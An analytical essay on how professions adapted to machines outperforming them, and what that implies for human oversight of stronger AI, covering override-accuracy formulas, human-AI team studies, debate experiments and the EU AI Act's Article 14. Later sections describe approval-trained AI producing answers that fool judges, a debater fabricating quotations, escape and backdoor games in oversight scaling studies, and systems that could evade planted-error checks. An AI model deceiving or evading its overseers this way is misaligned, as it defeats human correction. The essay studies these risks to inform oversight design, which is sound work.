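Many freelance translators' rates have fallen, while hospitals struggle to recruit radiologists. This contrast in pay is consistent with a difference in bargaining power. But even a powerful employer gains little from that power while the law requires a physician's signature. The chief executive of New York's public hospitals wants to replace radiologists, for example, but the hospitals cannot do so because of this requirement.

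The last explanation is that mistakes do more harm in some fields than in others. Fear of malpractice claims helps keep physicians involved, whereas chess players can defer to engines freely because a bad move harms nobody. Translation fits this explanation less well, because a mistranslated dosage can injure someone, yet clients still pay too little for careful checking. They may never hear about the mistake, and someone else may suffer from it. The risk of harm probably protects human checkers only where the people who choose the system also bear the consequences of its mistakes.

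A clear score seems to affect how soon a profession admits that the machine is better, while law and bargaining power seem to affect who keeps the work and on what terms. Five professions are too few to separate these explanations properly. American radiologists are legally protected and in short supply, and their errors have serious consequences. Any one of these might be enough to explain why they are doing well. Comparisons within one profession would reveal more, for instance between countries that do and don't let software report on scans without a radiologist, or between literary translators and translators of manuals.

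### Self-protection or discovery

Professionals who say their real skill was always something the machine can't do may be right, or they may be defending themselves. Psychologists have studied this defensive motive in several ways.

*Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (Cha, Baek and colleagues, 2020) found that a human champion's defeat at Go threatened people's idea of humans as rational and refined. In further studies, people prompted to compare humans with machines were more likely to see emotional responsiveness as uniquely human and as something humans do better than machines. The paper calls this social creativity, in which members of a group that loses on one measure start to value another.

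Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin report a similar pattern, which they call the "AI effect", in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They got the idea from the defensive way people talked about AlphaGo (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). In their main test, about 800 people read an article about either AI or trees, then rated how essential 20 traits are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines seem to lack, such as humour, morality and love. They did not give lower ratings to logic or language, although the researchers had expected them to.

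*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports the opposite result. Participants who read that robots had become very capable rated thinking, planning and communicating as less essential to humans (4.65 on a seven-point scale) than did participants who read that robots were still primitive (5.20). Ratings of desire, personality and emotion did not differ. Much of the conflict may come from the wording of the scale, which ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans". Someone who had just learned that robots plan well could choose a lower number without thinking that planning matters less to people.

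Machines' weaknesses don't fully explain which skills threatened workers emphasise. *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding* (Dolan, 2025) describes nine studies by Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki with more than 2,300 participants. People who read that automation threatened their jobs emphasised their creativity more than people who read about foreign competition. They did so even when the researchers told them that AI was excellent at creative work, and they did not emphasise social skills in the same way. The emphasis on creativity looks like self-protection. Another possible explanation, from Gamez-Djokic, is that people expect creativity to become more useful alongside AI, which would also explain why they did not emphasise social skills as they did creativity.

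People sometimes change the standard for human work as well. In an experiment in *Moving the Goal Posts*, participants judging a human's sculpture gave more weight to criteria that hardly apply to AI if they had first judged a sculpture made by AI.

These studies mostly concern the general public, and professionals may react differently. The best evidence about professionals comes from auditors, who check companies' accounts. Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Just before working on a case, some wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest. Those who wrote about a weakness were more likely to dismiss good advice that drew on AI. Both groups received advice of the same quality, so the difference must have come from how the auditors felt about themselves.

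Doctors seem to worry more about status than about losing their jobs. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap* summarises an Italian survey of radiologists in which 88.9% were not afraid of losing their jobs to AI, but 60.3% saw a risk to their reputation compared with other doctors. *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl, 2022) reports a survey of 164 medical students and 42 physicians about an imaginary AI system. Respondents who feared losing control over their patients' care were more opposed to the system. After accounting for that fear, the researchers found no separate link between fear of lost prestige and opposition, though respondents who feared losing prestige also tended to feel less competent and less unique. The students were more resistant than the physicians, perhaps because they had not yet developed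 skills they could be confident about. The survey can't show that the threat caused the resistance, and it included few radiologists.

A defensive motive doesn't make a claim false, so Thurston's view that mathematicians produce understanding is no less true now that they have a reason to repeat it. But a new self-image counts as a discovery only if people could have found out something unwelcome. *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (2026) describes people in jobs between their main career and retirement who gave AI some of their own tasks and compared its results with what they could do themselves. One found that the AI lacked a sense of pauses, emphasis and flow. The comparison was hardly neutral, since they were judging their own work, but it could have favored the AI.

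The five professions differ in how far anyone can test their new descriptions of themselves. Chess players and mathematicians mostly make claims about what their activity is for, which no experiment could refute. Radiologists and translators also claim that they can catch the machine's errors. This can be tested, and the reading experiments have already shown that it is only partly true for radiologists.

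### What famous cases leave out

The five cases are probably misleading because all of them are well known. In a hypothetical example, machines overtake 100 occupations, of which 20 adapt and 80 disappear. Researchers write about ten of those that adapt, because they have journals, associations and articulate members to interview, but only two of those that disappear. Ten of the 12 documented occupations (83%) have then adapted, although the true share is 20%. Dramatic defeats also attract more attention than slow ones, so public matches and famous forecasts are probably overrepresented.

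Less famous cases offer a partial check. Andrew Nelson and Jennifer Irwin studied how American librarians responded to internet search, using 199 articles that librarians had written for one another over 22 years. According to University of Oregon's *Researcher*, the librarians first dismissed search engines as a niche. Then they accepted them for simple questions but kept interpretation for themselves. Next they offered to work with the search companies, which preferred to work alone. Finally they helped develop scholarly search tools and came to see their role as connecting readers with sources rather than supplying the best answer. Nelson and Irwin call the early dismissal a "paradox of expertise", because many librarians already knew the technology from building searchable databases of their own collections (University of Oregon's *Internet search engines drove U.S. librarians to redefine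 themselves*).

Librarians, like chess players, dismissed the machines before redefining their own role, though the change took much longer than in Go or mathematics. The evidence has the same bias as in the famous cases, because people who had left librarianship were unlikely to write for its journals.

Studies of people still in the middle of the change give a less orderly picture. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026) followed Chinese digital painters over five years and found that they kept reconsidering which parts of a picture to claim as their own work. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one engineer complained that AI was "taking away all the fun parts", while testers, who had less creative work to lose, found the standing of their role in question. Radiation oncology staff in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026)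 feared becoming "AI babysitters", much as some translators call themselves word babysitters. None of these groups has had a public defeat like Kasparov's or Lee's, so concern about professional identity evidently doesn't depend on one.

A better sample would start with a list of occupations made before anyone knew how machines would affect them, and follow the people who left as well as those who stayed.

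## What the cases predict about human oversight of stronger AI

An overseer can do a good machine more harm than good, as a human partner can with a strong chess engine. If the machine errs at rate *e*, and the overseer catches a share *c* of the errors and spoils a share *f* of the correct answers, overrides raise accuracy only when

$$c\,e > f\,(1-e)$$

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. With *c* = 40%, the overseer fixes 20 of the 50 errors. With *f* = 3%, the overseer also spoils 28.5 of the 950 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 94.2%. Accuracy falls even though the overseer leaves 97% of correct answers alone, because there are nineteen times as many correct answers as errors.

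The break-even error rate is *f*/(*c* + *f*), or about 7% in this example. If the machine improves until *e* is 1%, only ten errors remain in 1,000 answers. With *f* at 3%, an overseer who caught all ten would still do net harm, because they would spoil about 30 correct answers. An overseer who caught 40% of the errors would have to spoil fewer than four of the 990 correct answers to produce a net gain.

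In practice *c* and *f* also change. People who rarely see a machine fail may override it less, which lowers *f*, but they may also stop looking closely, which lowers *c*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a seminar on human oversight, defines oversight as effective when it reduces harm, taking into account the risks that human intervention itself introduces.

### When a rare disaster justifies a worse average

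The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If an uncorrected machine error costs *M* and a spoiled answer costs *S*, overrides are worthwhile when

$$c\,e\,M > f\,(1-e)\,S$$

In the example with 5% errors, this holds once a machine error costs more than about 1.4 times as much as a spoiled answer.

Overseeing even a very accurate machine can be worthwhile if a few of its errors are catastrophic. Suppose the machine makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. One is a disaster, and the others each do one unit of harm, as does each correct answer the overseer changes to a wrong one. The overseer fixes about 40 ordinary errors but spoils 297 correct answers, adding roughly 257 units of harm. A 40% chance of preventing the disaster outweighs this if the disaster would do more than about 640 units of harm. A fatal drug dose could easily be that harmful if an ordinary error only means repeating a blood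 test.

This argument assumes that the overseer is as likely to catch a disaster as an ordinary mistake. If the chance of catching a disaster is only 5%, the argument holds only when the disaster would do more than 5,100 units of harm. It also assumes that overrides never cause disasters. An overseer who can pause the machine and ask for another check, instead of replacing its answer, does less harm when wrong, because a false alarm then causes only a delay.

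### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

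On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks show the difference well because the experimenters used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both. In classifying bird images, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored only 55% and the combination 69%. For every hundred reviews, people overturned four more of the AI's correct answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

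The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations, since the better party may have led partly by luck. This bias can't explain why the result turned positive when people were stronger. A more important limit is that people had the final say in over 95% of the systems, so the figures mostly describe a person accepting or rejecting AI advice. Explaining the AI's answers or stating its confidence made no significant difference.

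Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical participant saw about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and got no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people received both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30, though the plausible range includes zero). When people received explanations without feedback, the two together did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31).

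No experiment in the collection deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast. If Berger and colleagues are right, their reply is encouraging for jobs in which people soon learn whether they were right, but less so for oversight of stronger AI, because an overseer can't learn from feedback if nobody knows the right answer.

The original team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, covering 420 papers. Combinations of humans and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the same pattern appeared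 in an almost entirely new set of studies, so it is unlikely to be specific to older AI.

### Predictions from the four responses

Overseers in denial are likely to override AI too often, because they reject good answers along with bad ones. The auditors who dismissed good AI-based advice after thinking about their own weaknesses fit this prediction, and so do the radiologists who gave an AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. But denial did not last long in Go and mathematics, where the evidence was public, and radiologists who used blood-clot software came to reject fewer of its findings over time. Excessive overriding is therefore likely to last longest where nobody tracks whether overrides were correct, although some overrides will be justified even there.

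A profession that redefines its skill may adopt oversight as its new speciality without first showing that its members are good at it. Some radiologists now claim to govern AI, and some translators call themselves gatekeepers. They risk keeping the title after the machine has become too capable for them to oversee. The best evidence against this prediction is the review of OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, in which physicists found a real weakness in the proof's formal statement. A redefined role can be a safeguard if the part left to people is easier than the work they oversee.

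Teams of people and machines will probably be useful only for a time, as they were in chess. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that when the AI was stronger, teams did worse than the AI alone. But in most of these histories and experiments, a person made the final decision on every answer. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and they found a small gain that could be due to chance. The newer analysis also links divided work with better results, and in the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with fewer readings after AI had sorted the mammograms. Teams may therefore stay useful for longer if people and AI do different parts of the work.

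An overseer who always defers to the machine catches no errors and spoils no correct answers, so *c* and *f* are both zero. On average, this overseer may do better than one who tries to help. But no one can tell from the results that the safeguard is gone, just as no one could tell from years of ordinary games that KataGo was weak against rings. People who admit that the machine is stronger don't always defer to it, however. Shin Jin-seo, for example, sometimes calls KataGo's recommendations errors.

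### Where the comparison with games breaks down

A chess engine isn't trained to win the approval of the person who consults it, so its errors don't become harder to notice when someone looks for them. An AI system that developers train to win approval could learn to produce answers that look right to its judge, and its remaining errors would then be the ones the judge misses. A value of *c* measured on mistakes that weren't shaped by such training would overstate how well oversight works against this system.

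*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes an AI debater that routinely invented direct quotations or falsely claimed that its opponent had misread the question, instead of criticising the opponent's mathematics. These tricks were crude enough for researchers to recognise, but they may not recognise the tricks of a stronger system.

Games also give quick feedback. A chess player who loses a piece to a bad move often learns of the mistake within minutes. Berger and colleagues point to research showing that people learn well from accurate, prompt feedback and poorly when it is late or unreliable. Someone who approves an AI's plan for a power grid or a new drug might wait years to learn whether it was sound, so experience helps them much less than it helps a chess player.

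Unlike players, overseers can question the AI repeatedly, compare its answers, set one model against another, or refuse to act until they understand. The rules of chess forbid players to do any of this with an engine during a game. The histories of chess and Go therefore provide little evidence of how much these methods can help, but researchers have begun to test them directly.

### Questioning a stronger adviser

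Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people to answer questions with the help of an early OpenAI chatbot. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each participant got four questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's own answer was right for exactly three of the four, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

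People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. The override formula explains the four-point gap. People reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model was wrong, so *c* was 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 103 of the model's 576 correct answers, so *f* was about 18%. At these rates, overriding the model would improve accuracy only if it were wrong more than about a third of the time.

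In 20 of the 72 successes, the model changed its answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or combined its replies to work out the truth. Skilled questioning can therefore expose some errors, even when the questioner knows little at the start.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. These participants were better at resisting the model when it was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and reading the arguments did not help significantly overall. Their probability estimates were also less accurate. In a separate experiment, people who could check the system's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, so checking a stronger adviser can evidently reassure people without improving their judgement.

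An earlier study had found that people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that the people had probably supplied knowledge the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, much as grandmasters' feeling for quiet positions lost its value as chess engines improved.

### Debate and deceptive advisers

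In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides who is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and is right only half the time. Recchia and colleagues describe earlier work in which more capable consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more.

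*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises mixed results from debate. Debate can beat consultancy when the debaters have read a passage that the judge can't see, because they can present the relevant evidence. Its advantage was smaller when weak AI judges assessed stronger AI in mathematics, coding and logic, where a judge may see the evidence but not understand it.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges who heard a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who heard a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher. Its judges were still wrong in about two cases out of five. Weaker AI judges did not improve, which is a problem for plans to use them in place of people.

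The design of a debate can make up for some of a judge's weakness. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used an AI judge's verdicts to train another AI. When the researchers weakened the judge but let the first debater reply to the criticism, the trained model became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, preliminary experiments showed no benefit from adding the reply.

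Volunteers on the forum LessWrong have tried a version with deliberate deception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed such an experiment to explore whether people could get useful work out of advisers they can't trust. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a human player advised by three stronger players faced the engine Komodo 12. One adviser was honest and two were trying to make the player lose, and the player didn't know which was which.

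Unlike ordinary computer chess, the games include an expert who means to mislead. One deceptive adviser said afterwards that a liar can't easily back down from a bad suggestion whose faults are subtle, and thought the player had already stopped trusting them. This suggests that watching how advisers respond to objections might help detect deception. But an honest adviser may also stand firm, and a few games with human advisers can't show how often a weaker judge would pick the honest one, let alone how often they would do so with AI advisers.

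### Oversight success and the Elo gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how oversight fails as the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI grows. They had AI models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it. They gave each model separate Elo ratings as Guard and Houdini, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps.

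They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so if *Gⱼ* and *Hⱼ* are the two sides' ratings at step *j*, the chance of success over *n* steps is

$$P(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H_j - G_j)/400}}$$

A chain of small steps helps only if the overseer begins with an advantage. Suppose the gap is 400 points and the game favours neither side. A single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. Splitting it into two steps of 200 points lowers the chance of success to 5.8%, because each step succeeds 24% of the time and both must succeed. If the game instead gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time and the two-step chain succeeds 58% of the time.

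The table gives the estimates for the four games at a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps for each.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

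Debate looks far safer than the others, but a judge could get 50% by guessing. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained much more from general ability than defenders did, but stronger models were only better at writing backdoors that worked, not at hiding them.

These percentages are poor forecasts of real oversight. The models were following instructions to deceive, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out. Chatbot Arena votes reflect what people like as well as what a model can do. The more useful result is that the outcome depended on the task as well as the gap in ability, so designers can improve an overseer's chances by choosing tasks that favour the overseer. Computer-checked proof is an extreme example of such a task.

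### What Article 14 asks of overseers

European law relies on human oversight but does not settle any of these questions. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

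When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police, migration and border authorities where they consider this requirement disproportionate. A second check helps most if the two people make different mistakes, and much less if both trust the machine for the same reason.

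The duties are law, but providers don't have to meet them yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, asylum and criminal proceedings. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates in July, partly because technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

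*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) makes the main objection to such duties. Most research suggests people can't provide the protection policymakers expect from them. Requiring a human overseer therefore creates a "false sense of security", encourages governments to adopt flawed algorithms, and makes vendors and policymakers less accountable for the resulting harm. The translators who called themselves scapegoats described a similar problem.

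The objection is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 of the EU's AI Act with Article 22 of its data protection regulation, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". A clerk who approves every decision may satisfy Article 22 without overseeing anything, but shouldn't satisfy Article 14, which requires effective oversight. Someone who monitors the whole system and can intervene may protect people better than the clerk, even without seeing each case.

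That demand will be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* warns that providers may do no more than notify overseers that the bias exists. The organisations that use the system control workload and training and must appoint competent overseers, but they have no matching duty to make those overseers aware of the bias. A regulator also cannot prove automation bias from a single decision, especially when nobody knows the right answer.

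Warnings could also make people so wary that they reject good answers. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this, preferring occasional human error to letting machines decide. That choice is coherent if the aim is to protect human autonomy rather than to reduce mistakes.

Regulators could test for false assurance by planting known errors among ordinary cases, as researchers did with mammograms, and counting the errors that overseers fix and the correct answers they wrongly change. Article 14 sets no threshold for either. With a system stronger than its overseers, the test could only include errors that somebody already knows how to recognise, and a system that misled its overseers might make different ones.
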